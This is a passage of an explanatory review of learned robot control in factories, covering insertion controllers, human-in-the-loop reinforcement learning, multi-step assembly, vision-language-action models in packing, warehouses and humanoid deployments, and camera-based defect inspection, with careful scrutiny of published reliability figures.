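Two conventional methods also did worse. One used depth cameras to measure the positions of the cable and hole, and the other tracked them in ordinary images and calculated each correction with a standard formula. Reflections, hidden features and noisy depth readings caused many of their failures. The researchers acknowledge that more precise, more expensive industrial 3D cameras could reduce the depth errors. They also left out a conventional depth-based method for grasping, because industry already automates similar grasps with specialised equipment. The comparison therefore supports learned control with inexpensive cameras, but it doesn't show that the best conventional system would fail.

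### Reinforcement learning in simulation

Kim and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the real cell before choosing imitation learning. The robot's exploratory movements repeatedly damaged cable tips and the soldering iron, and the controller often settled on poor solutions. Training in simulation avoids the damage, but the controller then has to work on a real robot whose friction and sensors differ from the simulated ones.

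The controllers that Ma and colleagues trained in simulation receive the approximate position of the hole and the forces on the robot's fingertips, but no images. Fifteen times a second, they output a small change in position and rotation, which a compliant controller carries out.

The reward formula has to discourage the robot from pushing down too early. Older formulas simply reward closeness to the final position, so a robot can gain reward by moving down while the part is still on the rim. Ma and colleagues multiply the reward for depth by two other factors:

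depth reward = weight × closeness to full depth × exp(−κ × sideways error) × g

Here, κ sets how quickly the reward falls with sideways error, and g is 1 if the part's rotation is within a set limit and 0 otherwise. Moving down therefore earns almost no reward when the part is well off-centre or turned the wrong way. Separate rewards for alignment stay active throughout. On a simulated hexagonal hole with 0.1 mm clearance, the controller reached 98.2 percent success by the end of training. With an older formula, success stayed near zero when the robot trained on the full depth from the start, but reached 96.5 percent when it learned a shallower insertion first.

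To prepare the controller for real hardware, the simulator varies friction, the arm's stiffness and sensor noise, and adds a constant error to the hole's position. In some simulated attempts, it also sets the force readings to zero so the controller does not rely on them completely.

Ma and colleagues then tested the controllers on a real arm with a clearance of 0.02 mm, without any further training.

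| Shape | Successes with force readings | Successes without force readings |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Hexagonal | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Triangular | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| L-shaped | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Hexagonal, with the hole position wrong by up to 3 mm | 38 of 45 | 31 of 45 |

Across the first four rows, force readings raised success from 56 to 94 percent, a difference too large to be chance. In the last row, the gap was seven successes in 45 trials, which could be luck. The average peak force was also lower with force readings, at 2.65 newtons compared with 3.08 without them.

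In simulation, Ma and colleagues also tested conventional methods, including spiral search. These succeeded 20 to 29 percent of the time over eight tasks, compared with 91.9 percent for the learned controllers with force readings. An engineer who tuned a search to one particular part might do better.

A factory might want to reuse one controller for many parts. In simulation, controllers kept nearly all of their reliability when the clearance changed, but averaged only 70.6 percent success on a new shape. Success depended heavily on the training shape. A controller trained on L-shaped holes succeeded 75.3 percent of the time on triangular ones, while one trained on triangular holes succeeded only 32.6 percent of the time on L-shaped ones.

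The controller trained only on simulated hexagonal pegs transferred best on average among those trained at 0.1 mm clearance, so the researchers tested it on eight real tasks that it had not trained for. It succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts, including 59 of 60 with three connectors from electric-vehicle battery circuits.

The system also completed all 20 tasks in a public insertion benchmark called ManipulationNet, the first perfect score under the rules it used. But with so few attempts, a robot whose true success rate is 86 percent would get a perfect score about 5 percent of the time.

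The learned controllers handled only the insertion. Each insertion began with the part already in the gripper, and someone had guided the arm to the hole to record the hole's position. In the benchmark, motion-planning software picked up the pegs and carried them to the holes. A production line would also need a way to locate the holes automatically. Other researchers use learning for more of the task. In *From Reach to Insert*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use imitation learning to bring the part to the hole and reinforcement learning with touch sensors to insert it. Their method succeeded 67 percent of the time at a clearance of 0.05 mm and cut the maximum force by 60 percent. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) presents controllers that work from camera images and insert parts with shapes they were not trained on.

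### Reinforcement learning on the real robot

The alternative is to train on the real robot with a person ready to take over. HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, works this way (Luo, Xu et al., 2024, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*).

An operator first records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes roughly 5 minutes. These examples train a network to recognise when the task is complete. Next, the operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises by itself, and the operator takes control with a handheld device when it gets stuck or is about to cause trouble. Each training step draws half its data from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice, which also includes the corrections.

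The robot receives a reward only when it completes the task. To judge earlier movements, a second network learns to estimate the future reward that each action will lead to:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × value of the next action

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards are worth less. If γ is 0.99, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 at the start, and one after 100 steps is worth 0.37. The robot therefore learns to work quickly as well as reliably, whereas an imitation controller tends to copy the pace of its demonstrations.

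Luo and colleagues tested a robot on 12 tasks, with 100 trials each, and it succeeded every time. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training. Several came from electronics and car assembly, although the tests took place in a laboratory.

| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | Imitation with a similar amount of human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 100% | 29% |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 100% | 79% |
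| Picking up and inserting a USB connector | 2.5 h | 100% | 26% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 h | 100% | 41% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 100% | 2% |

A hundred successes in a row support a claim of about 97 percent reliability, so these results alone don't show that the controllers are ready for a factory. The memory-card task was also easier than the real job. The robot pushed the card fully into its slot but did not engage the lock, so that the researchers could easily remove the card for the next trial.

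The robot needed human corrections to learn the harder tasks reliably. When Luo and colleagues removed the corrections but supplied 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48 percent on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot never succeeded at either task.

In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), a robot had to pick up a building component by suction, insert it and seat it fully. HIL-SERL succeeded in 93.0 percent of pickups, 96.7 percent of the insertions that followed and 91.1 percent of the final seatings. Multiplying these rates gives an 82 percent success rate for the whole job, compared with 36 percent for imitation learning. A new method that also uses human corrections completed all 100 trials.

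*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this family of methods for using reinforcement learning for the whole task and for not accounting enough for changes in what the camera sees. A factory could address the first problem by using taught motions for the easy steps, as Neuromeka does. Fragile parts would still be a problem. Luo and colleagues trained on computer components without damaging them, but at Neuromeka the exploration repeatedly broke things. Whether the method is suitable therefore probably depends on how much contact the parts can withstand.

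### Products with several parts

Assembling a product with several parts requires a series of successful insertions. In *Refinery*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2025) noticed that a controller with an average success rate of 80 percent nearly always succeeds from some starting positions and often fails from others.

Refinery uses this pattern in two ways. During extra training in simulation, a statistical model predicts the success rate for each starting position and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software trains at the position where predicted success plus twice the uncertainty is highest, then updates the model. Before the real robot inserts a part, the software chooses a starting position from the region where simulated attempts succeeded most often.

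On ten pairs of real parts, the original controllers succeeded in 76 of 100 attempts. Extra training raised this to 92, and choosing the starting position raised it to 97. Choosing the starting position is especially attractive because it requires no change to the controller. In simulated assemblies with several parts, it raised the average success rate per step from 83.6 to 94.5 percent by itself, about as much as the extra training did.

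Tang and colleagues then had a real robot build three 3D-printed products, ten times each. The parts had a clearance of 0.5 mm. When a step failed, a person corrected it so the run could continue.

| Steps per product | Steps completed | Products completed without help | Expected if steps failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 73% |
| 7 | 65 of 70 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 5 | 44 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 53% |

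The robot completed 146 of 160 steps, or 91 percent, but only 19 of 30 products without help. It completed 29 with at most one intervention per product. The published counts are slightly inconsistent. For the first product, three steps failed across two runs, so one run should have needed two interventions, but the paper reports that one was always enough. The second product has the same discrepancy.

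In some failures, a part slipped in the gripper. In others, the robot pushed so hard that it moved parts it had already assembled. Simulation had predicted that the robot would complete 98 percent of the first two products and 74 percent of the third, well above the real results.

Fabrica addresses a harder version of the problem, in which one arm holds the unfinished product while the other inserts the next part, sometimes from the side. Software uses computer models of the parts to plan the assembly order, grasps and movements, and learned controllers carry out the insertions. The robots have no cameras or external force sensors. Tian and colleagues had them build seven products of five to nine parts, three times each, with up to three attempts at each step.

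The robots completed 80 percent of the steps, compared with 23 percent when they followed the planned path without correction. Controllers trained only on the other six products also reached 80 percent.

In a separate breakdown by number of attempts, the average success rate for the seven products rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 69 percent with two and 79 percent with three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have brought it to about 90 percent. The researchers also tried shifting the part by 2 mm between attempts, in a direction that a general vision-language model chose from ten video frames of the failed insertion. They describe two cases in which this worked but give no success rate.

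Fabrica completed almost none of the products without human help, 81 percent with one intervention, and 95 percent with two. Almost every product needed help because the same difficult steps kept failing. For example, the beam takes four insertions, and the robots completed 75 percent of them. If failures were independent, about a third of the beams would have needed no help, but every beam needed exactly one intervention.

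In Refinery, a single step also caused most of the failures for the product with the lowest success rate. Improving the average controller may therefore help less than redesigning the worst step (for example, with a better fixture or gripper) or leaving it to a person.

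## General-purpose robot models on a single industrial job

Neuromeka's engineers spent more than a year dividing one soldering job into steps and building a small controller for each. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is meant to reduce that work because it is already trained on many robots and tasks. Public evidence that this works in production is still limited. Siemens adapted a well-known VLA to one packing job, but the success rate was lower than the team had hoped. Nomagic, a supplier of picking robots, reports better results, but it runs its VLA under the supervision of older software. Companies with humanoid robots mostly publish hours worked and items moved, which don't show how often a person had to help.

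### Adapting a VLA to one job

At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, each product is packed in a cardboard box with a transparent bag that holds a manual and a connector cable. The packer takes one bag from a heap and fits it into the space beside the product. Nothing may stick up above the product, or the box won't close flat. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Siemens team tried to automate this job with two robot arms and the pretrained model π0.5. This is the same model that did poorly at cable insertion on the motor line.

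The team first had to find a method that a person could demonstrate through the robot. Operators controlled the arms remotely with a virtual-reality headset's tracked controllers. Human packers shake the bag so that its contents sink to the bottom, then curl it to fit the gap. Operators could not do either consistently by remote control, so the team developed a method in which one arm grips an empty part of the bag, lifts it so that the contents sink under their own weight, and puts it in the box. The other arm pushes any loose parts into the gap and presses the bag flat. Developing this method took about 900 recordings in a laboratory copy of the workcell.

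The team then had about two weeks in the factory. It began with easy heaps and made them harder in three rounds.

| Recordings made in the factory | Condition of the bags | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Few bags, all easy to reach, contents settled at one end | 693 |
| Round 2 | As before, but the robot had to move some bags before gripping them | 199 |
| Round 3 | Dense heaps with scrambled contents, as in production | 1,401 |
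| Recovery | Failed grasps, several bags picked up at once, bags badly placed | 242 |
| Total | | 2,535 |

After each round, the team fine-tuned π0.5 by continuing its training on recordings of the new job. After each of the first two, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. LoRA needs so little memory that they could run it on the industrial computer in the workcell. After the third round, they retrained the whole model on a computing cluster.

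The team then tested each new version in the workcell, and it had to succeed at least 70 percent of the time before they moved on to harder heaps. They also recorded recoveries from failures they had observed, with the operator deliberately steering the robot into a failed state and then demonstrating the way out. Zhu and colleagues suspect that these staged failures may not match the ones the model causes itself. They would prefer to let the model run and have an operator take over when it goes wrong, much as HIL-SERL does.

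The 2,535 factory recordings are a modest amount of data, about 10 hours in total or 14 seconds each on average, but the project involved much more than recording them. The team also refined the remote-control software at length and reviewed every recording by hand. Even with a pretrained model, the job needed a carefully engineered workcell, for which the team made special gripper fingertips, installed light panels and built fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place.

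### Delay, memory and camera views

A large model takes time to turn an image into a movement, and the robot may keep moving in the meantime. If an arm moves at 20 cm a second and the model needs a tenth of a second, the arm will be 2 cm from where the camera saw it when the model's output is ready. Stopping the robot during each computation would avoid this but make its motion jerky.

Like the Neuromeka controllers, π0.5 outputs a short sequence of movements at a time. The Siemens team used a method called real-time chunking, which starts calculating the next sequence while the arm is still carrying out the current one. It treats the movements the arm will finish in the meantime as fixed and makes the new sequence continue smoothly from them. Other software fills in the path between the model's commands, because the arms expect a new command 500 times a second. Zhu and colleagues found this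 arrangement critical for smooth and accurate motion. Delay also harms the training data, because operators who receive late feedback tend to overcorrect, and the recordings include these overcorrections.

The standard π0.5 model also has no memory of earlier steps, another reason the team gave up on shaking the bag. Halfway through a shake, the camera images look much the same whether the robot has shaken the bag once or five times, so nothing in the model's input indicates when to stop. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, presented models with short- and long-term memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes.

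Poor camera views caused a large share of the failures in Erlangen. The robots' wrist cameras were at a steep angle to the box, and the bag or the gripper often blocked the view. More recordings from the same cameras cannot supply the missing information. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the idle arm's wrist camera to give the model a second view, which would cost little.

Precision is harder to judge from the packing job, because the bag only had to go into a gap and lie flat. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of work up to early November 2026, concludes that general models do not remove the limits that a particular robot's hardware sets on force, delay and contact. Those limits matter more for a connector with a tenth of a millimetre of clearance than for a plastic bag.

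### The bag-packing results

In the final tests, the robot emptied a bin of 30 randomly placed bags, with one minute for each attempt. The team removed the bag after every attempt, successful or not. One trial used bags with settled contents. Two others matched production conditions, and Zhu and colleagues classified the failures in those two.

| Failure | Share of failed attempts | Typical cause |
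|---|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% | Small parts hidden under the manual, or a cable hook caught on it |
| Several bags picked up together | 23% | Edges of transparent bags hard to distinguish |
| Bag not fully in the box | 15% | Blocked camera view, or a bad grip earlier on |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% | Gripper not deep enough, at a bad angle, or closed on the contents |

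The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some attempts included several errors. Zhu and colleagues write that the final success rates "did not meet expectations" but do not publish them, and they cannot be calculated from the relative frequency of the faults. The two realistic trials covered at most 60 bags, so even a perfect result would have supported a claim of only about 95 percent reliability.

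The most common fault came at the end of the job, after the robot had carried the bag to the box, so better grasping would not have fixed it. A simple height sensor above the box could probably detect most of these faults before the lid closes, and a mechanical press might prevent some of them. The team proposes scoring each stage of the task separately so that it can tell whether a new version has improved the step that fails most.

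The trial is unusually credible because Siemens published a disappointing result despite having good reason to present its product well. But the trial covered only one job and one model, with two weeks of work on site. More time, or a newer model with memory and better camera positions, might have produced a system the factory could use.

### Nomagic's VLA for the difficult cases

Nomagic gave its VLA a narrower job. The company's robots already pick and pack warehouse orders with conventional software, which sometimes gets stuck and needs a person to step in. Nomagic trained the VLA on the most common of these situations. *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brack.Alltron, Switzerland's second-largest online retailer, is the first customer to use it. By Nomagic's own count, the VLA has roughly halved the rate of robot-caused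 interventions in live operation.

The company gives no starting rate, number of picks or test period. It also counts only interventions that the robots caused, so there may be additional stoppages with other causes, such as a jammed conveyor. Without a starting rate, the practical value of the improvement is hard to judge. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs help every 8 hours on average would complete 37 percent of eight-hour unstaffed night shifts without help. Halving the rate to one intervention every 16 hours would raise that to 61 percent. But if the robot started at one intervention every 10 minutes, halving the rate would still leave an average of 24 per shift.

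Roland Brack, the retailer's founder, told Kahn that the robots now run autonomous shifts at night and on Sundays. This suggests that interventions are fairly rare, or that some can wait until morning.

Nomagic says that its VLA does not reach 99.9 percent success by itself, and that no other supplier's VLA does so at a customer's site either. The older software, which the company calls a harness, catches the VLA's errors and enforces safety limits. Nomagic says that the combined system exceeds 99.9 percent. The admission about VLAs is easier to believe than the claim about the combined system, since it does not help sell the product.

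Markus Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist and formerly a robotics researcher at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that training in simulation and on remote-controlled demonstrations can bring a model to about 80 percent success on a fairly wide range of tasks. Wulfmeier considers that rate basically useless in a warehouse and thinks even one intervention an hour can often make automation uneconomical. If every failure needs a person, one intervention an hour at 600 picks an hour means a success rate of 99.83 percent, close to the company's 99.9 percent.

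The main expense is probably keeping a trained person within reach during every shift, including the nights and weekends when a robot would otherwise be most valuable. The interventions themselves matter less. One two-minute intervention an hour reduces the robot's output by about 3 percent and accounts for a small part of somebody's wage. A site with many robots can share the trained person among them, so Wulfmeier's limit applies most strictly to small installations.

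### Laundry, parcels and 60,000 products

Physical Intelligence lets other robot companies fine-tune its models for their own machines. In February 2026 it published results from two of these companies. Weave Robotics used the π0.6 model to fold clothes at a San Francisco laundry. The robot ran autonomously 92 percent of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Ultra used the same model to pack customers' orders in a warehouse at 165 packages an hour.

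The 92 percent is a share of time, like availability. For nearly five minutes of each hour, the robot was not working autonomously, which could mean one long intervention or about thirty ten-second ones. RoboHorizon describes the human help in Ultra's warehouse as minimal but gives no number. AI Engineer, a conference site that profiles the company, notes that Ultra's staff step in when necessary and that their corrections become new training data.

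Sereact, a German company, makes a picking system that needs no training on individual products. The Swiss logistics company MS Direct uses it in a warehouse that holds more than 60,000 different products. The first picking robot MS Direct tested could not cope with that range. PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) reports that the Sereact robot handles about 1,500 single-item orders a day, works through the night and paid for itself in about nine months. MS Direct attributes the quick payback partly to Switzerland's high wages.

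The payback is good evidence that the robot is useful, because the customer reports it and a robot that constantly needed human help would be unlikely to recover its cost so quickly. But at 1,500 orders a day, the robot would pick about 550,000 items a year, less than 2 percent of the 32 million that MS Direct moves. The robot's orders are all single-item, which makes them simpler to pack than orders with several products.

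### Humanoids at BMW and GXO

A humanoid is a type of robot body and a vision-language-action model (VLA) is a type of controller, so a robot can have one without the other. Humanoids are relevant here because their makers promote them as general-purpose machines and because their deployments have some of the longest running times in the field.

Figure AI, a Californian company, tested its Figure 02 robot for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot put three sheet-metal parts at a time onto a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about one load of three for each of the 30,000 cars in the title.

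Figure AI set three main targets: a full cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in over 99 percent of cycles, and no interventions during a shift. It published the targets but not the results. Its totals average one load every 150 seconds, but the running time may include periods when the line did not need parts, so the robot may have met the 84-second target. At that average rate, a ten-hour shift would have contained about 240 loads, and the placement target would have allowed misplaced parts in two of them.

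The company discloses more about hardware. The forearm failed most often, because it packed three joints, their wiring and a circuit board into a small space that was hard to cool. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed that board and the cables that flexed with the wrist. The company describes hardware failures as minimal but gives no count.

BMW Group confirms that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars, though it gives the period as ten months. The scale was smaller than early statements implied. In February 2025, Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, described a "fleet" of robots doing end-to-end work for the carmaker. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot had practised outside production hours until sometime in March, then moved to live production, where it still did one limited task. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that the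 whole pilot used two robots.

Figure 03 now has a harder job at the same plant, picking unsorted parts from large containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. It uses a VLA called Helix 02. BMW told Automotive Logistics that it is focused for now on validating the application and gaining experience, and gave no target for the number of robots (*Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*). Each robot works for four to five hours and then charges while another takes over, so continuous work needs at least two.

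Figure AI's largest reliability claim comes from its own headquarters. In May 2026 it livestreamed three Figure 03 robots sorting packages. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) reports that the company had counted about 249,560 packages after 200 hours, or about one every three seconds. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that after the first day, with more than 28,000 packages sorted, Adcock announced that there had been no failures. If a misplaced package counts as a failure, that record would support a claim of about 99.99 percent reliability, far better than any VLA has achieved at a customer's site, according to Nomagic. If "no failures" means only that the robots never stopped, the claim does not cover sorting accuracy. The company also chose the packages, layout and lighting, which it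 could not do in a customer's warehouse.

Agility Robotics has much more operating time. Its robot Digit, which has birdlike legs and simple grippers, lifts plastic totes from mobile robots onto conveyors at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Agility Robotics (2026) says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there under a contract that began in June 2024. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports an accuracy of about 98 percent, citing the company. If that figure counts individual totes, Digit failed on about 2,000 of them. For comparison, Nomagic says its robots make two million picks a month for the fashion retailer Zalando alone.

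Digit has run for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, by Agility's count. The company's fleet software also tracks availability and mean time between incidents, which would be more useful to a buyer than total hours.

Agility Robotics had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, according to a securities filing cited in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). The company plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for about $102,000 a year. At that price, its 2025 sales would cover a year's rent for fewer than 18 robots. More than half of the revenue came from selling five robots to one of Agility's own investors, according to DonanımHaber's *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu*, which cites Business Insider.

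Demand may be growing. GXO has agreed to use Digit at two more sites from early 2027, and after more than two years of experience with the robot, it would be unlikely to expand if Digit were a nuisance. Crowe reports Agility's claim that a single customer has placed orders worth more than $300 million for Digit 5. According to DonanımHaber, these orders depend on the robot's speed, uptime and success in placing objects, so the terms take some account of reliability.

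### The dispute between general and specialised models

Supporters of general models argue that they could make more small jobs worth automating by lowering the cost of installation. Conventional robot software can take weeks or months of on-site programming for each task, which is too expensive for many small jobs. A general model might instead learn a new job from a few days of demonstrations. Researchers from Physical Intelligence add in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that the internet supplies text and images for training but no recordings of robot actions, so developers have to create that data. If a model works on many kinds of robot, developers can collect data from all of them.

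Figure AI adds that parts in a factory shift and rotate in their containers, which fixed motions cannot handle. This is true, but it supports learned control of any kind, including Neuromeka's small controllers, which also correct for parts that move.

Wulfmeier argues for specialising because warehouses produce an endless variety of rare situations, and a model has to handle nearly all of them before the robot can work without constant help. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 picks would come up about 20 times a month in Nomagic's work for Zalando but might never occur in a laboratory. Nomagic therefore wants to master individual tasks with data from its working robots and combine them into a more general system later. Nomagic has reason to promote this strategy, because it benefits companies that already have many robots in use, as Nomagic does.

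The best published evidence on general-purpose models in a single job comes from laundry work. Physical Intelligence reports that, after both models were fine-tuned for the same job, robots with π0.6 worked autonomously for a significantly larger share of the time than those with its predecessor, π0.5. This supports using a general model, because the user gets such improvements without redesigning its own system. In another comparison, the company added Weave's recordings to the pretraining data as well as using them for fine-tuning. Interventions per load of laundry fell by 50 percent and repeated missed grasps by 42 percent.

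The second result shows the value of job-specific data at least as much as the value of generality, because the additional pretraining data came from the same job. A better test would keep Weave's recordings and remove those from other robots and tasks. If the robot then needed more help with the laundry, the removed recordings must have been useful.

The two sides' methods are more alike than their slogans suggest. Siemens and Weave both fine-tuned a general model for a single task, and Nomagic uses a VLA for its specialised task. The sides disagree mainly about where the next improvement will come from. Siemens's result could mean that general models are not ready for such work, or only that 10 hours of recordings were too few, and the trial cannot show which.

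Engineers at a particular factory could compare a general-purpose model with a system built for the job by giving both the same task and the same budget, including engineering hours, and running each long enough to measure how often people have to intervene. They could then change the product and measure how much work each system needs to recover. The general-purpose model should have its greatest advantage after the change. That advantage would matter little to a plant that makes one motor for ten years, but a contract packer with a new product every week might accept a somewhat less reliable robot to get it.

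## Automatic inspection and process adjustment

Neuromeka's factory still relied on a worker to catch the robot's faulty cable joints. Some factories now use cameras and learned models for part of that checking. Other learned models predict measurements from machine data, so a controller or an engineer can correct a process before it makes more bad parts. In a test at Bosch, inspection software caught all 104 defective parts but also rejected about one good part in nine. Process adjustment in chip factories needs less human help, because a simple formula calculates each change and fixed limits keep it small.

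### Two ways to train a detector

Factories produce few defective parts, and nobody can list every possible defect in advance, so much of the research concerns detectors that learn only from images of good parts. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one. A large pretrained image network converts each small square of an image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. The software stores these lists for the good parts, leaving out near-duplicates. When a new part arrives, the software compares each square of its image with the stored ones. The square's anomaly score is its distance to the closest matches, so a scratch scores high if nothing like it appears on any good part. Adding a new product is quick because the network needs no further training.

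Other detectors of this kind use a network trained to reconstruct images of good parts, and they flag whatever it reconstructs badly. Both kinds detect unfamiliarity rather than damage, so they may flag a harmless speck of dust. They can also overlook something that is missing. Roming and colleagues found that their method often missed an empty vial or a piece broken off a wall plug, perhaps because the background in the gap looks normal by itself.

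The alternative is to train on images in which people have labeled the defects. Such a detector can identify the type of defect, which is useful if a factory tolerates some types but not others. But it needs examples of every type, and it may miss a type that was missing from its training images. Examples of rare types can take a long time to collect. The Bosch team had 1,099 images of one type and only 27 of another. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) proposes filling such gaps with artificial images of defects, but its results are preliminary.

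### From a score to a decision

A detector outputs a score, and the factory has to choose a threshold above which it rejects the part. Roming and colleagues have only images of good parts, so they set the threshold by holding back an eighth of those images when building the store. They find the score that 95 percent of the values in the held-back images fall below and multiply it by a constant, usually between 1.3 and 1.5. Any area that scores above this threshold counts as defective.

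A lower threshold for flagging parts catches more defects but rejects more good parts. When defects are rare, even an accurate detector will reject more good parts than defective ones. Suppose 1 part in 1,000 is defective, and the detector flags 99 percent of defective parts and 1 percent of good ones. Out of 100,000 parts, 100 are defective and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good parts. Only 99 of the 1,098 rejected parts, or 9 percent, are defective, so the people who re-check them see about ten good parts for every bad one.

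Raising the threshold would save them much of this work but could still be a mistake. In the invented comparison below, each re-check costs 50 cents, each defect that reaches a customer costs $200, and the people re-checking recognise every defect.

| Per 100,000 parts | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts flagged | 99% | 90% |
| Good parts flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Parts to re-check | 1,098 | 190 |
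| Share of those truly defective | 9% | 47% |
| Defects missed | 1 | 10 |
| Total cost | $749 | $2,095 |

At these prices, a re-check is worthwhile whenever a part's chance of being defective exceeds 0.50 ÷ 200, or 0.25 percent. The threshold can therefore still be right even if a large majority of alarms are false. But the calculation depends on people staying alert to a defect they seldom see.

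A detector that estimates its own uncertainty can accept parts that are clearly good, reject those that are clearly bad and send the rest to a person. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* takes this approach because accepting a bad part and rejecting a good one have different costs.

### Results on harder benchmarks

For several years, researchers compared defect detectors on MVTec AD, a public set of images of industrial products, until nearly all the leading methods scored close to 100 percent. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder replacement with more than 8,000 images of eight products. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting.

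Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, tested one leading reconstruction method on both sets. The method scored a randomly chosen defective image higher than a randomly chosen good one from the same product 99.7 percent of the time on the old set and 63.4 percent on the new one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Part of the drop may come from shrinking each picture to 392 pixels across, which can erase a tiny defect, and from training one model for all eight products. The winner of a 2025 contest on the same images built on the same method but divided each picture into tiles to preserve detail.

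That contest scored how accurately each method outlined the defects. Its measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged pixels that are truly defective) with recall (the share of defective pixels that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Method | F1, same lighting as in training | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, an older method | 3.7% | 3.4% |
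| EfficientAD, an older method | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, the 2025 winner | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD, May 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The newer methods are far better on average, but their scores vary widely between products. Under familiar lighting, SuperADD scored 88.5 percent on fabric, 26.4 percent on wall plugs and 11.6 percent on metal cans. On cans under mixed lighting, it scored 0.4 percent, which means it outlined almost nothing correctly.

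A factory can reject a part if the software flags any piece of a scratch, even if it outlines the scratch poorly, so an F1 of 57 percent does not mean that the method misses 43 percent of defective parts. But F1 depends on the threshold, and Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Benchmarks to Reality* that researchers often leave the choice of threshold out of their tests. A method can rank parts well and still be unusable if nobody can find a suitable threshold without examples of defects.

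Rankings were also unstable in tests on a factory's own parts. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) tested 19 detectors on small, shiny metal parts for Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The images came in three groups with different colouring. Each detector's score was the average of its F1 for good images and its F1 for defective ones. One detector scored 0.86 on the first group and 0.17 on the second. Another came first on the third group but scored 0.50 on the second. No detector did well on all three groups, and the best score with all three groups combined was 0.77.

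The second group's test set contained only ten images with defects, so one more or one fewer detection could change a score noticeably. The researchers also suspected that some of the training images labeled good showed defects. They ran every detector on its own training images and marked for expert review any image that at least six detectors flagged. Other factories could copy this check with little effort, and it is useful because a detector trained on a scratched part labeled good may treat similar scratches as normal.

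With each of these detectors, Los Alamos left the final decision to an inspector. Its software highlights suspicious areas, which the inspector accepts, dismisses or redraws. The finished inspections then become training data. Previously, inspectors looked at the images in one program and typed their decisions into a spreadsheet, which did not record where on the part they had seen a defect.

### A factory test with fuel injector needles

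The clearest factory counts come from Bosch, which makes fuel injectors for cars. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station that inspects injector needles on a production line in India. The station turns each needle through a full circle, stopping 18 times. At each stop, one camera photographs the seat, which seals the injector, and another photographs the shaft.

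Two networks trained on labelled defects examine the images. One outlines individual marks on the seat, and the other checks the shaft images for a bent or badly aligned needle. The station rejects a needle if the second network finds a fault in at least three of its 18 shaft images.

In a separate test on 261 individual images, the seat network found only 37 percent of the marked defects, and only 53 percent of its detections were correct. Reflections can hide a mark from one angle and reveal it from the next, so using 18 views gives the network more chances to find a defect but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If each image of a good needle independently had a 5 percent chance of causing a false alarm, 18 images would cause at least one for about 60 percent of good needles.

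The results on complete needles were close to that. When the station rejected a needle for any detection, it caught all 104 defective needles but also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones.

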